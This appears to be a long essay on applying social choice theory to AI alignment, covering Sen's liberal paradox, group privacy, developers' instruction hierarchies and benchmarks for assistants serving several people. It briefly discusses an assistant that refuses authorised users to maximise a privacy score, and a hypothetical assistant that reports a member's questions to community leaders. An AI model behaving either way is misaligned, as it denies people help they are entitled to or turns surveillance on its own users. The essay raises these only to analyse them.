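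Unlike with Arrow's theorem, better measurement doesn't remove the conflict here. Suppose Prude scores her first, second and third choices 10, 4 and 0, and Lewd scores his 3, 2 and 0. The totals are 10 for nobody reading, 7 for Prude reading and 2 for Lewd reading, so under the sum rule Lewd can't read the book. If Lewd were more malicious and scored his 20, 2 and 0, the total for Prude reading would be 24, and she would have to read it. Either way, one person's reading depends on how strongly the other feels about it. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) argued that a person's claim over her private life comes from the personal nature of the choice, not from the relative strength of anyone's preferences.

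### Agreements, meddling and limits on action

One reply is that people can give up their rights. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both would get an outcome they prefer. But each would then be tempted to cheat, since Prude would rather leave the book unread and Lewd would rather read it. A contribution to *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a discussion on the Crooked Timber blog, points out that their deal is a contract the state would have to enforce, so the law has to make value judgements after all. Somebody would also have to check what each of them reads, which would intrude on the private lives their rights are meant to protect.

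If there is only one copy of the book, Prude and Lewd might not need a contract. If Prude is allowed to take it first, she will read it to keep it from Lewd, and both will prefer this to Lewd reading it. But a language model can write the same page for both of them, so this solution doesn't apply to AI.

Another reply is to disregard preferences about other people's choices, which are external preferences in Dworkin's sense. The economist Julian Blau showed in the 1970s that the paradox arises only when people have meddlesome preferences of this kind. John Stuart Mill had already argued in the nineteenth century that people should be free to do as they please unless they damage others' interests, and that disapproval alone is not such damage.

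Green (2019) formalizes Mill's rule in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*. A change is permissible if some group wants it and it harms no one else's interests. Moving from nobody reading the book to Lewd reading it is permissible, because Lewd wants it and Prude loses only the satisfaction of stopping him. The change isn't a Pareto improvement, because Prude objects.

Green also proves that Mill's rule and the Pareto principle coincide under certain conditions. One condition is, roughly, that nobody objects to a change everyone else wants if it leaves their own interests intact. Prude does object to such a change, so the proof doesn't cover her. Still, it suggests that the two principles conflict less often than the paradox implies, at least among people who don't meddle.

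Applying Mill's rule still requires a view about which interests people have. Green notes that someone could hold that every preference creates an interest, which would turn Mill's rule back into the Pareto principle. Prude could say that living near people who read such books harms her. A designer who rejects this claim is making a moral judgement about interests, and can't derive that judgement from the preference data.

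Another response is to define rights in terms of actions instead of rankings. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) argue that Sen's formulation often conflicts with the ordinary idea of a right and misses important kinds of rights. They instead define a right as the actions a person may take, with the outcome depending on what everyone does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick also saw rights as limits on action, restricting what individuals, groups and institutions may do to a person even before any social contract exists.

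*On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights* (Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2006) gives the example of two passengers in a train compartment. The smoker would most like to smoke alone, but would rather smoke in company than not at all. The non-smoker would most like him not to smoke, but would rather leave than sit in the smoke. If the train company allows smoking, he smokes and she leaves. If he needs her permission, she refuses and both stay. Their preferences are the same in both cases, and the outcomes differ because the company gave the right to decide to a different passenger.

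This approach removes the contradiction from Sen's story, because a society that only limits actions doesn't have to rank the three options. The conflict remains, because if Prude and Lewd are each free to read the book or not, Lewd will read it, although both would have preferred Prude to read it. Suzumura and Yoshihara note that other theorists have proved several versions of the paradox for rights of this kind.

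Sen accepts that controlling one's own choices is part of liberty, which he calls its process aspect, but he thinks that achieving what one chooses in private life, its opportunity aspect, also matters. An association can give its members control by providing a button for withdrawing their records, but the button is of little use if the records have already gone to 100 laboratories that won't delete them.

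Sen's own solution lets liberty and unanimous preference each give way sometimes, depending partly on which priorities the people affected endorse. Sugden (1993), in *Rights*, defends the action-based view against Sen's complaint that it is inflexible about such trade-offs. Sugden argues that if rights matter because people could agree to them as terms for living together, there are good reasons not to trade one violation off against another. This argument is more convincing for a few basic rights than for every chatbot setting, since people are unlikely to have agreed that a preference about tone must never give way.

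Someone also has to decide which rights people have. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) considers a constitution that all members of a community accept. If its writers choose the right actions to protect, paradoxes like Sen's should be rare and cause only small losses. Suzumura and Yoshihara describe a procedure in which people first choose the rules together, judging the rules themselves as well as their likely results, and then act under them. In both accounts, the group decides which choices belong to each person. In most AI systems, the developer has made that decision without asking the people it affects.

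### Whether Sen's theorem applies to RLHF

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Sen's theorem to models trained on human feedback. Mishra concludes that no democratic way of training a model can protect the private ethical preferences of more than one annotator, and that a model aligned with everybody is therefore impossible. Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build models for particular groups or tasks rather than for everybody.

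In Mishra's example, two annotators rank three possible answers to whether a political party is fascist: "fascist", "not fascist" and "complicated". From most to least preferred, Annotator A ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and Annotator B ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra argues that respecting the annotators' personal preferences puts "complicated" above "fascist" and "not fascist" above "complicated", and that this leads to an inconsistency.

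But these rankings don't produce a cycle. "Not fascist" comes out on top, and no unanimous preference contradicts this, because A and B disagree about whether "fascist" is better than "not fascist". To reproduce Sen's cycle, B would have to rank "fascist" first, "not fascist" second and "complicated" third. That ranking makes no sense for an annotator whom Mishra describes as strongly opposed to calling the party fascist.

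Sen's theorem doesn't depend on this example, since it covers all possible preferences. A more serious doubt is whether annotators have any protected choices over a model's answers. In Mishra's definition, a choice is protected when the options differ only in features private to one person. If a model gives everyone the same answer, changing that answer changes what every user reads, so the choice isn't private to any annotator. The theorem needs at least two people with protected choices, and here there may be none. Annotators can still have good complaints about the answer, which are reasons to weigh their views fairly but don't entitle any of them to decide for everyone.

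A personalised answer may matter mainly to the person who reads it. One of Mishra's examples is a student who doesn't want to encounter language she considers racist. If the model can change its language for her alone, it is reasonable to let her decide. Building a separate model for each class wouldn't be enough, since students in the same class can disagree but would all get the same answers.

Sen's paradox can arise again even when each user gets their own answers, but only if users care a great deal about what other people read. Suppose Farah opposes a party that Greg supports, and an assistant can give each of them either a critical or a favourable account of it. Each would like to read the account they agree with, but cares more about what the other reads. The table ranks the outcomes for each person from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

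| Farah reads | Greg reads | Farah's ranking | Greg's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Critical | 1 | 4 |
| Favourable | Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Critical | Favourable | 3 | 3 |
| Favourable | Favourable | 4 | 1 |

If each chooses freely, Farah picks the critical account and Greg picks the favourable one, which is the third-best outcome for both. Each would prefer to swap. The pattern comes from an example by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, in which two hostile neighbours choose colours for their houses.

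Few people would want a developer to swap Farah's and Greg's accounts. The developer can avoid the issue by asking each user only about her own answers, so the data contains no preferences about other people's screens.

### Personalisation within limits

An answer can affect other people even if only one person reads it. If a user asks for help finding a former partner's new address, only the user sees the reply, but the former partner has the most at stake. Personalisation therefore needs limits that protect people outside the conversation.

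Kirk and colleagues' "personalisation within bounds" divides these limits into three tiers. Governments or international bodies set restrictions that nobody may switch off. Within them, the company providing the model may add its own restrictions and requirements. The user then adjusts whatever is left, such as the assistant's tone or the values it should emphasise. Mill's rule could help settle how strict the upper tiers should be, because it requires whoever sets a limit to identify an interest that the limit protects, such as a former partner's safety. A neighbour's distaste for someone's choice of fiction would not qualify.

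Choices that seem personal are harder to classify when their combined effect can damage something people share. Kirk and colleagues include polarisation among the risks of personalisation. One user who chooses an assistant that always agrees with her politics barely affects anyone else, but if most voters did the same, they might find it much harder to understand one another.

Some researchers hope that competition can make companies serve users even if no one sets rules for the companies. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, model a market in which each company offering an AI system has its own aims for what users do. For example, a drug manufacturer may want its assistant to steer doctors towards its products. Each user chooses the provider that helps her most and then acts on its advice.

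The main result requires the companies' biases to offset one another. Suppose one company values a doctor's decision at h + b, where h is the benefit to her patients and b is the extra profit from its own drug. A rival values it at h − b. The average of the two is h, which is what the doctor cares about. If she is getting poor advice, switching to better advice raises this average, so at least one of the companies must gain from the switch. That company has a reason to offer a better assistant and win her business.

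With many users, the researchers also assume that each company's aims split into separate parts, one for each user. If companies can personalise their systems, every user does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned assistant that knew only what all the companies know. If each company must offer everyone the same system, the market can settle into a state where the assistants reveal almost nothing useful. A company may withhold information from everybody because it dislikes what some users would do with it.

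Collina and colleagues tested their assumptions on survey data, with existing language models standing in for the companies. The main assumption held approximately, and more closely when there were more models to choose from. But demographic groups stood in for the users, so the test can't show how well the models would serve individual members of those groups.

The theory also assumes that users know which assistant is best for them, and that a user's welfare depends only on her own actions and on facts about the world, so in the theory other users can't harm her. Such a market would give a stalker an assistant that serves him well, without counting the harm to his victim. The result therefore supports personalisation for choices that affect only the person making them, but it provides no reason to remove the limits that protect others.

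### How developers rank users, businesses and outsiders

Some developers publish rules for how their models should handle these conflicts. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions mainly by who gives them. In the December 2025 version, OpenAI's own fixed rules come first, followed by instructions from the business that built a product on the model, and then the user's. Default settings rank below all of these, and users can change them unless OpenAI or the business forbids it. Some of the fixed rules prohibit the model from helping people cause severe harm, which protects people who never give it instructions.

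Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar order of trust, with Anthropic first, businesses (called operators) second and users third. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users, but the constitution explicitly bars them from turning Claude against users. For example, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and it should not help an operator collect users' data illegally. Under the constitution, Claude should also consider the interests of people who give it no instructions, such as the other side in a negotiation.

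The constitution comes close to describing a personal sphere when it discusses legal activities that endanger only the person asking. It says Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally favour her autonomy. This approach depends on whose interests are at stake, so it can give a different answer from ranking instructions by who gives them. If the patients' association deploys an assistant, the association is the operator and its charter is an operator's instruction. A member who asks the assistant to leave out her record is only a user. A simple ranking would favour the association, even though the record is hers, unless a fixed rule or the law protects her.

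Users didn't vote on either company's rules, and both sets of rules leave a lot to the model's judgement. The rules state what the companies intend, so they can't show how reliably the models follow them. But outsiders can read the rules and object to a particular boundary, which they can't do with a preference hidden in a reward model.

### When opting out defeats a shared good

The simplest way to give members control in the patients' case is to let them opt out. The 40 who would lose from sharing withdraw their records, and the other 60 share theirs. If the research works with any number of records, the 60 gain 1 unit each and nobody loses. The total is +60, compared with −20 if everyone has to take part and 0 if nobody does. The association doesn't have to weigh some members' interests against others', because each member gets the outcome she prefers.

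Now suppose the research needs at least 80 records. When 40 of the 100 members leave, the research fails for everyone, and the supporters lose a benefit they wanted and were willing to contribute to.

| Rule | Records released | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody shares | 0 | 0 |
| Everybody must share | 100 | −20 |
| Opt-outs, and any number is enough | 60 | +60 |
| Opt-outs, and the research needs 80 | 0 | 0 |
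| Opt-outs, but 20 opponents accept compensation | 80 | +20 |

The last row uses the same idea as the deal between Prude and Lewd. The research needs 20 more records, and an opponent loses 2 units for each one, so the supporters must compensate the opponents with 40 units of their total gain of 60. Each supporter keeps a third of a unit, and no opponent is worse off. This works only if supporters can transfer something that the opponents value as much as their privacy. If they pay in money, the poorest opponents are the most likely to accept, which would be a troubling way to decide whose medical history to expose.

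Compensation fails if the research needs all 100 records, because the opponents would then lose 80 units in total, more than the supporters gain. Each opponent could also stop the project alone, so she could demand far more than she would lose.

A group can fail to produce a shared good even when enough of its members want it. Suppose the research needs only 50 records and will produce a treatment for every member, including those who opt out. Each supporter gains 1.2 units from the treatment and loses 0.2 in privacy, for a net gain of 1. With 60 supporters taking part, any one of them can withdraw, keep her privacy and still get the treatment. If 11 of them do this, only 49 records remain and nobody gets the treatment. As with driverless cars, each person has a reason to want everyone else to follow a rule that she is exempt from.

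The association could let members consent on condition that enough others do, so that nobody exposes her record to a study that never takes place. This reassures hesitant supporters, but it doesn't persuade the 40 opponents. To persuade them, the association could reduce what they lose, for example by having researchers analyse the records on a secure computer that never releases individual files. If this cut each opponent's loss from 2 units to 0.5, compensating 20 of them would take 10 units instead of 40.

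The remaining option is compulsion, which again requires weighing some people's losses against others' gains. Many countries require doctors to report infectious diseases such as tuberculosis, even without the patient's consent, because secrecy could lead to other people's deaths. The association has a much weaker case, since it would impose losses of 2 units on 20 people who refused so that others could gain 1 unit each. It also has less authority than a legislature. If it wants the power to compel members, it should get their agreement before they know whether they will gain or lose from a particular release.

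### Data that reveal something about a whole group

Opting out may not even protect the people who do it. Suppose 45 of the 60 released records mention a serious sleep disorder. An insurer that reads the results can estimate that any member of the association has a 75% chance of having it, and might charge all 100 members more for car insurance. The 40 who withdrew would pay more too, although nobody has seen their records. The estimate may be a poor guide to any one of them, but the insurer still profits from using it across the group.

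Some writers, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, argue for group privacy mainly because of this problem. Group privacy is the protection of groups against harmful collection and use of information about them. Technical protection for individuals doesn't provide it. Differential privacy, for example, adds random noise so that published results barely change whether or not any one person's record is included. That protects a member's own record, but the insurer could still make almost the same estimate without that record.

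Group privacy can protect individual interests even if the group has none of its own. Each of the 100 members has an interest in a fair insurance price, and none can protect it alone. An individualist can therefore support a collective decision about which results researchers may publish or sell. The 60 supporters also can't always rely on Mill's rule when they release their own records, because the release may damage the interests of the other 40. But almost all medical research reveals something about people who took no part, and if every such person had a veto, nobody could publish that smoking causes cancer. Members have a stronger claim to control uses that single them out for worse treatment than to control knowledge about the illness itself.

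Indigenous peoples have developed some of the most detailed rules for collective control. In one well-known case from the 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University took blood samples from members of the Havasupai tribe, who live in and around the Grand Canyon. The members understood that the research was about diabetes, but researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. The migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. In 2010, the university agreed to pay $700,000 and return the remaining samples.

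Individual consent failed in this case because donors didn't expect these uses. But better consent forms wouldn't have solved the whole problem, because even if ten donors had knowingly agreed to research on inbreeding, the results could still have stigmatised every Havasupai person, including those who refused.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019. Under these principles, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and have authority over how others use it. Those who work with the data are responsible for showing how their work supports the people concerned, whose rights and wellbeing should come first throughout. The alliance designed CARE to complement the FAIR principles, which are meant to make scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable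 and reusable but don't address who has the authority to share it.

The principles affect what data AI developers may train on as well as how the finished system behaves. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition for the Māori language from recordings that its community contributed. It has kept control of the recordings instead of handing them to large technology companies, so that Māori people can decide who uses them and who benefits. A developer that asked each speaker separately might have obtained valid consent from many of them and still taken control of the language technology away from the community.

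A designer can't apply CARE unchanged to every group. Its claim to authority rests on Indigenous peoples' rights to govern themselves and on a long history of outsiders taking their land, objects and knowledge. A patients' association has neither, but it does have procedures through which members can make decisions. "People with sleep disorders" and the users of a chatbot have no such procedures. A developer who wants to respect the privacy of such groups has nobody to ask, and may have to rely on laws that forbid harmful uses.

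### When a group restricts its own members

Authority that protects a group from outsiders can also give it power over its members. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka calls limits on outsiders "external protections" and limits on members "internal restrictions". He defends many external protections but is much more critical of internal restrictions. For example, a rule that stops a company from taking a community's recordings is an external protection, while one that stops a member from publishing recordings of her own voice is an internal restriction.

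The American case *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978) shows how one rule can raise both issues. The Pueblo, a self-governing Native American people, gave membership to the children of men who married outsiders, but not to the children of women who did. Julia Martinez, whose children were excluded, sued. The US Supreme Court held that federal law did not allow her to bring this claim against the Pueblo in federal court. The decision protected the Pueblo from outside control, but it meant she could seek a remedy only from the institutions that had made the rule. Either outcome would have involved a loss for someone who values both self-government and equality.

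AI systems could make internal restrictions easier to enforce. Suppose a religious community instructs its members' assistant not to discuss contraception or how to leave the community. A scheme that puts community rules above users' wishes would allow this, because the assistant would still be personalising within the community's bounds. Yet the rule mainly controls what a member may learn about her own life, and other members have little at stake beyond their disapproval. If the assistant also reported her questions to the community's leaders, it would be a means of surveillance.

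The common argument that members who dislike the rules can leave works for a chess club, but it is much weaker when leaving means losing one's family, home or medical support, or when the restricted assistant is the member's main source of information about how to leave. If a group's authority rests on its members' freedom to leave, its assistant should at least tell them what it won't discuss, let them use other sources, and not pass on their questions.

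The patients' association could face the same problem in reverse. Suppose it votes against sharing its pooled data, but a member with a rare complication wants to give her own record to a team studying that complication. The association may refuse to release the pooled data, and it can object if her record would reveal something about other members. Otherwise, the members who voted no have only a preference about what she does with her own medical history. An assistant that blocked her request because of the vote would be applying a decision about the pooled data to her own record.

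## Testing whether a system has treated both levels fairly

A designer has to test the finished system because it may not respect the way she divided choices between a group and its members, even if that division was sensible. Tests usually produce a score, and the choice of score can determine in advance which kind of system scores higher. Measuring how often each person gets the answer she wants favours a personalised model, while measuring how closely the answers match those of the group as a whole favours a pooled model, which learns from everyone's answers together.

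### How the measure can decide the winner

Suppose each of the 100 members of the patients' association asks an assistant to choose the sharing setting for her own record. Sixty members want sharing on and 40 want it off. The designer could measure the assistant's performance in three ways.

Individual satisfaction is the average, over all members, of how well the assistant serves each one. In this case, it is the share of members who get the setting they want. Worst-group satisfaction is the same average for whichever group the assistant serves worst, so it applies maximin to groups. Distance from the population's distribution compares the proportions of each answer, regardless of who gets which. A common version is the total variation distance:

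distance = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

Each p is the share of people who choose an answer, and each q is the share of the model's answers that match it. The distance is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when the model gives none of the answers that people choose.

The table compares three assistants. The personalised one chooses correctly for 57 of the 60 supporters of sharing and 28 of the 40 opponents. The balanced one chooses correctly for 48 supporters and 32 opponents. The pooled one turns sharing on at random 60% of the time, regardless of who is asking, so its figures are averages over many trials.

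| | Individual satisfaction | Worst-group satisfaction | Distance from the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 85% | 70% | 0.09 |
| Balanced | 80% | 80% | 0.04 |
| Pooled | 52% | 40% | 0 |

Each assistant is best by one measure. As with the car-free streets, the pooled assistant would suit a board that wants to know how many members favour sharing, but it would not suit members who want the right setting for their own records.

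### What the model should do, and for whom

Wu and Bodhwani separate the question of what a model should do when people disagree from the question of whose answers define success. Researchers often mix up the two.

A claim that a model is "pluralistic" is too vague to test until someone has specified what the model should do and whose views define success. Designers might want the model to cover the range of views that people support (Overton pluralism), follow a particular perspective when asked (steerable pluralism), or give each answer as often as people do (distributional pluralism). The relevant people might be a whole population, the residents of a country or region, or a subgroup such as women over 65.

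Each aim needs its own measure. To test whether a model covers a range of views, Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring both coverage, the share of people's views that the model includes, and validity, the share of the model's views that people hold. Suppose people hold four views on car-free streets, and a model lists six views, including three of those four. Its coverage is 75%, but its validity is 50%. Measuring coverage alone would reward a model for listing more views, even ones that nobody holds.

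To test whether a model follows a group's perspective, the designer has to check that it moves towards the group's real answers and not just away from its own default. Suppose 70% of a group supports a policy. A model supports the policy 50% of the time by default, and 95% of the time when told to answer as a member of the group. The model has responded to the instruction, but its distance from the group has grown from 20 to 25 percentage points.

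Of the 70 papers that Wu and Bodhwani collected, 29 specified an aim and real people to measure it against. None of these tested whether a model covers the views that people in a particular country or subgroup support. The selection criteria were strict, so other researchers may have done related work, but this looks like a gap. An assistant for a religious community, for example, might present one official view and leave out positions that many members consider reasonable.

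### When the total is right and the groups are wrong

A model can match a population's overall answers perfectly and still be badly wrong about every group in it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, a population consists of two equally large groups. In the first, 80% of people choose answer A over answer B, and in the second, 20% do. A model reverses these proportions, giving answer A 20% of the time for the first group and 80% of the time for the second. Both the population and the model split 50:50 overall, so the distance between them is 0, but the model's distance from each group is 0.6. If it answered individual members in these proportions, it would give them the answer they prefer only 32% of the time, compared with 50% if it chose at random.

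The distance for a single group can also hide an omission. Suppose the members of a group split 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers. One model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%, and another predicts 60%, 30% and 10%. Both are at a distance of 0.1 from the group, but the first leaves out an answer that 10% of the group chose. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking separately whether a model omits any of the less common answers.

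Testing every group separately gives unreliable figures for small groups. If 25 people from a group answer a question and 40% say yes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The group with the worst score will often be a small one just because its figures are noisy. A designer who reports a worst-group score should therefore say how many people are in each group and how uncertain the figures are.

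Improvements can also be uneven. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on estimating how different social groups had answered three surveys, then used some of the real answers to correct the estimates. The correction improved agreement with the surveys by 16.3% on average, sometimes with only one to ten real examples, but it made the estimates worse for some groups. A developer who published only the average would hide this from the people in those groups.

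### Whether models reproduce the differences between groups

A model can be nearly right about every group and still misrepresent how the groups differ. In *Population Fidelity*, Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) propose three measures to detect this. Accuracy measures how close the model's answers are to each group's real answers. Adaptability measures whether the model's answers differ between groups as much as the real ones do, and structure measures whether the model shows the right groups as similar or different.

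All three measures depend on the distance between two sets of answers, which is how far along the answer scale one would have to move responses to turn one set into the other. Confusing "very happy" with "quite happy" therefore counts as a smaller error than confusing it with "not at all happy". The measures are:

accuracy = 1 − average distance between the model and the survey for each group

adaptability = A or 1/A, whichever is smaller, where A = typical distance between groups in the model / typical distance between groups in the survey

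structure = rank correlation between the model's and the survey's distances for all pairs of groups, or 0 if the correlation is negative

For example, when the model Mixtral-8x7B answered a question about happiness, the typical distance between two groups was 0.033, compared with 0.115 in the survey. The model's adaptability was therefore about 0.29. Measuring structure alone would not reveal that a model had reversed every group's answers, because the groups would be exactly as far apart as before, but measuring accuracy usually would.

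Da Silva and colleagues tested eight models, some with extra training on cultural values, using World Values Survey questions about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and social trust. They divided respondents from five countries into up to 687 groups by characteristics such as age, sex and education. Across 164 combinations of model version, question and method of obtaining answers, the median accuracy was 0.832, but the median structure was only 0.060. The models' answers were usually close to each group's, but they barely reflected which groups resembled each other.

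A simple baseline that predicts the survey's average distribution of answers for every group, regardless of demographics, shows how both results are possible. It matched or beat the models' accuracy in 157 of the 164 combinations. The baseline had an unfair advantage because it was calculated from the real survey answers, which the models had to predict. But it shows that a model can reach an accuracy of 0.83 without any knowledge of how groups differ, so that figure is poor evidence that a model understands the groups.

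Models without the extra training made the differences between groups too small in 43 of 52 combinations. This is compatible with Chen, Zhu and Zheng's finding that simulated people exaggerate political differences, because they measured how much of the variation in answers political views explained. That share can be high even when groups are close together, if the members of each group answer almost identically. In the nine combinations where the differences between groups were too large, structure was above 0.1 only once, so the additional variation was mostly between the wrong groups.

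Extra training on Mexican survey answers raised models' agreement with Mexico's average by 0.038, but a combined score for accuracy, adaptability and structure within Mexico fell by 0.010. Reporting only agreement with the average would have hidden that decline.

Da Silva and colleagues chose to combine the three measures by multiplying them and taking the cube root. The mean score was 0.243, while an ordinary average would have given 0.451. Their method is better for deciding whether a model can stand in for a population, because a model that does very badly on one measure can't make up for it with the others. Accuracy, for example, can't compensate for confusing the groups.

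These results come from one survey, and all the prompts were in English. With respondents divided into so many groups, some groups are also probably small, so their answers partly reflect chance. Even a perfect model would then score below 1 on structure, so the models may be somewhat better than 0.060 suggests.

### Separate ratings or a joint choice

Testing is harder when several people receive a single answer, because designers have to decide what counts as the right answer. Researchers who build recommender systems for groups have faced this problem for years. Suppose three friends rate a Thai restaurant 5, 5 and 1, and an Italian one 4, 3 and 3. The Thai restaurant has the higher average, 3.67 to 3.33, but the friends talk it over and go to the Italian one. Whether a system was right to recommend the Thai restaurant depends on whether designers test it against the friends' separate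 ratings or the choice they made together.

When the friends rate options separately, they usually do so from a personal standpoint, so their ratings leave out what they would give up to keep each other happy. The joint choice includes this, but it may also reflect who spoke first or most forcefully. Neither is clearly the correct standard. Testing a system against both can show that it does well on one and badly on the other, which a single score would not reveal.

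Few datasets contain both individual and group preferences. Mezei and Eickhoff (2017), in *Evaluating Music Recommender Systems for Groups*, complain that researchers often invent groups by merging the preferences of separate individuals. This can make a test circular. If a researcher defines an invented group's preference as the average of its members' ratings, a system that recommends the item with the highest average will score best, even if real groups would choose something else. Mezei and Eickhoff instead recorded the individual and shared preferences of real groups listening to music, and used them to compare existing methods.

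Another approach is to ask outsiders. In *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026), participants saw five fictitious people's ratings of ten restaurants and a recommendation for the group, then rated whether the recommendation was fair to everyone, whether the members would agree on it, and whether the members would be satisfied. Asking these questions separately is useful because a fair recommendation can leave everyone mildly disappointed. But the participants were guessing how other people would feel, and no one actually ate at the recommended restaurant.

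Technical details can distort the results even when researchers agree on a standard. Suppose a test checks whether a group's real choice is among a system's top 10 recommendations out of 100. A system that gives every option the same score has learned nothing, so it should pass 10% of the time. But if the testing program lists the real choice first whenever scores are tied, the system passes every time. *Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?* (2026) investigates whether how ties are handled has inflated recent gains, and recalculates each method's score as the average over random orderings of tied options.

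Agreement isn't a reliable sign of satisfaction either. In *AI Tour Meeting*, Kikuta (2026) had groups of three language models with different personalities plan a day trip. A meeting reached consensus when all three said they were satisfied with the plan. When their preferences conflicted, 94% of meetings still reached consensus, but 11.3% of participants had a satisfaction score of 4 or less out of 10. In one meeting, the others repeatedly rejected a participant's proposals and then urged her to finish, so she accepted a plan that later scored 3. These results show that a test which counts agreements can miss participants who gave in, but they don't measure how often people give in, because the participants were models and another model judged their satisfaction.

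### Assistants that serve several people

The benchmark by Yang and colleagues that includes the test of the chief executive and the engineer has two other tasks. In one, the assistant guards confidential information, such as a salary database, that only some users may see. The researchers score it on privacy, which is whether it keeps the information from unauthorised users, and utility, which is whether it helps authorised ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but 60.4 for utility, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.1 and 84.1. Both scores are needed because an assistant that refused everybody would have perfect privacy while failing the users with a right to the information.

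The length of the conversation also matters. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score was 99.7 after one round and 91.1 after ten. A system might therefore protect a member of the patients' association in a short test but expose their private information in a long discussion.

In the remaining task, the assistant has to find a meeting time that suits everyone who must attend. The best of the 26 models, GLM-5.3, succeeded 80.1% of the time. To find out why the task is hard, Yang and colleagues gave four models the same meetings but let a single organiser speak for all the participants. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from keeping track of separate people rather than from the scheduling itself.

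All three tasks have fixed rules for weighing users. For example, a list determines who may see the confidential information, and everyone required to attend a meeting counts equally. The benchmark therefore can't test whether models would find a fair compromise without such rules, but it can show when a model replaces the rules with its own assumptions. In one variation, the researchers gave the most authority to users with junior job titles and told the models to ignore titles. Three of the four models followed the instructions about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which suggests it still gave some weight to seniority.

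*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing compromise. In each of its 650 tasks, an assistant plans a trip within China for two to six people. Each traveller has a hidden list of things they insist on, would like, would rather avoid or refuse. The assistant has to discover these by asking questions in a group chat, and it can split the group for some activities or ask people to compromise.

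The final plan earns a traveller 2 points for each thing they insisted on and 1 for each thing they would have liked. It loses 2 points for each thing they refused and 1 for each thing they wanted to avoid. If u₁ to uₙ are the travellers' totals, the main scores are:

group utility = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ − penalty for splitting the group) / n

group fairness = 100 × lowest u / highest u

The benchmark also measures how many preferences the assistant discovered and whether the plan is feasible. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest on both utility (10.47 points per person) and fairness (54.2%). It discovered 64% of the travellers' preferences, compared with 31% or less for the other eight models. No model produced feasible plans more than 12% of the time. Most of the plans scored for utility and fairness therefore failed at least one basic check, such as having a hotel for every night.

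The low fairness scores are weaker evidence of unfair treatment than they appear. A plan that gives two travellers 2 points each scores 100%, while one that gives them 6 and 10 points scores only 60%, although both travellers are better off under the second. People with longer lists of wishes can also earn more points. If one traveller has five strong wishes, another has ten, and the plan grants them all, the fairness score is 50%.

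Cheng and colleagues score plans against the preferences travellers hold after any compromises. If a traveller agrees to change her requirement from flying to high-speed rail, the train earns the same 2 points that the flight would have. This measures whether the assistant kept to the agreement, but not what she gave up. The benchmark also stores everyone's original preferences, so a designer could score each plan against those too. A large gap between the two scores would show that some members had given up a lot to reach the agreement.

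### What simulated users leave out

Both benchmarks use language models to play some or all of the users. This makes tests cheap and repeatable, but the results depend on how the simulated users behave. When Yang and colleagues replaced the model playing the users with a weaker one, success at arranging meetings fell by 3 to 28 percentage points with the same assistants. Scores from different simulators are therefore not comparable.

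The travellers in Cheng and colleagues' benchmark follow strict rules. They never volunteer a preference, and speak mainly when the assistant addresses them or when a plan violates something they feel strongly about. Some tend to compromise when asked, up to twice each, while others politely refuse to give up anything important. These rules make it easier to tell whether the assistant asks good questions. But real people interrupt, change their minds after hearing each other, and sometimes agree to something they later resent.

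Yang and colleagues asked people to rate 60 of their scenarios, and 80.6% of the plausibility ratings were at least 4 out of 5. That is good evidence that the situations are realistic, but not that simulated users react as real ones would. A developer could use simulations to find obvious failures and then test the assistant with a smaller number of real groups. Each person should rate the result privately, before and after the group discusses it, so that the developer can compare the individual ratings with the group's choice.

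### A protocol for reporting results

Wu and Bodhwani suggest that researchers report, at a minimum, what the model is supposed to do, whose answers define success, how they collected those answers and the model's, and which measure they used. A designer who compares a group's values with its members' should take seven further steps, applied here to the patients' association.

1. State the standpoint. The report should give the exact wording of each question, say whether members answered for themselves or for everyone, and say how long they had to think.
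2. State the level of the data. Each figure should have a label that shows whether it describes one member, an average, a full distribution or a decision by the association. This helps readers avoid the ecological fallacy.
3. State the scale. The designer should explain how she compared one member's gain with another's, and whether a different method, such as giving every member the same range, changes the result.
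4. Check for overlap. If the charter has a weight of its own, the designer should list what it adds to the views of the members who voted for it. She should also count people who belong to several sections only once.
5. State the rule. She should choose how to weigh members before seeing the results, explain why, and report what other reasonable rules would recommend.
6. Define the personal sphere. The report should list the choices that each member makes alone, the effects on other people that limit those choices, and who drew the boundary.
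7. Report results at both levels. Individual results should include the worst-off members as well as the average, and group results should show whether the system kept to the association's decisions. A single combined score should never replace them.

For the last step, the association might publish a table like this one, which assumes that the research can use any number of records:

| | Records released, out of 100 | Total change | Members who get the outcome they prefer | Largest loss to one member |
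|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody must share | 100 | −20 | 60 | 2 |
| Nobody shares | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Members may opt out | 60 | +60 | 100 | 0 |

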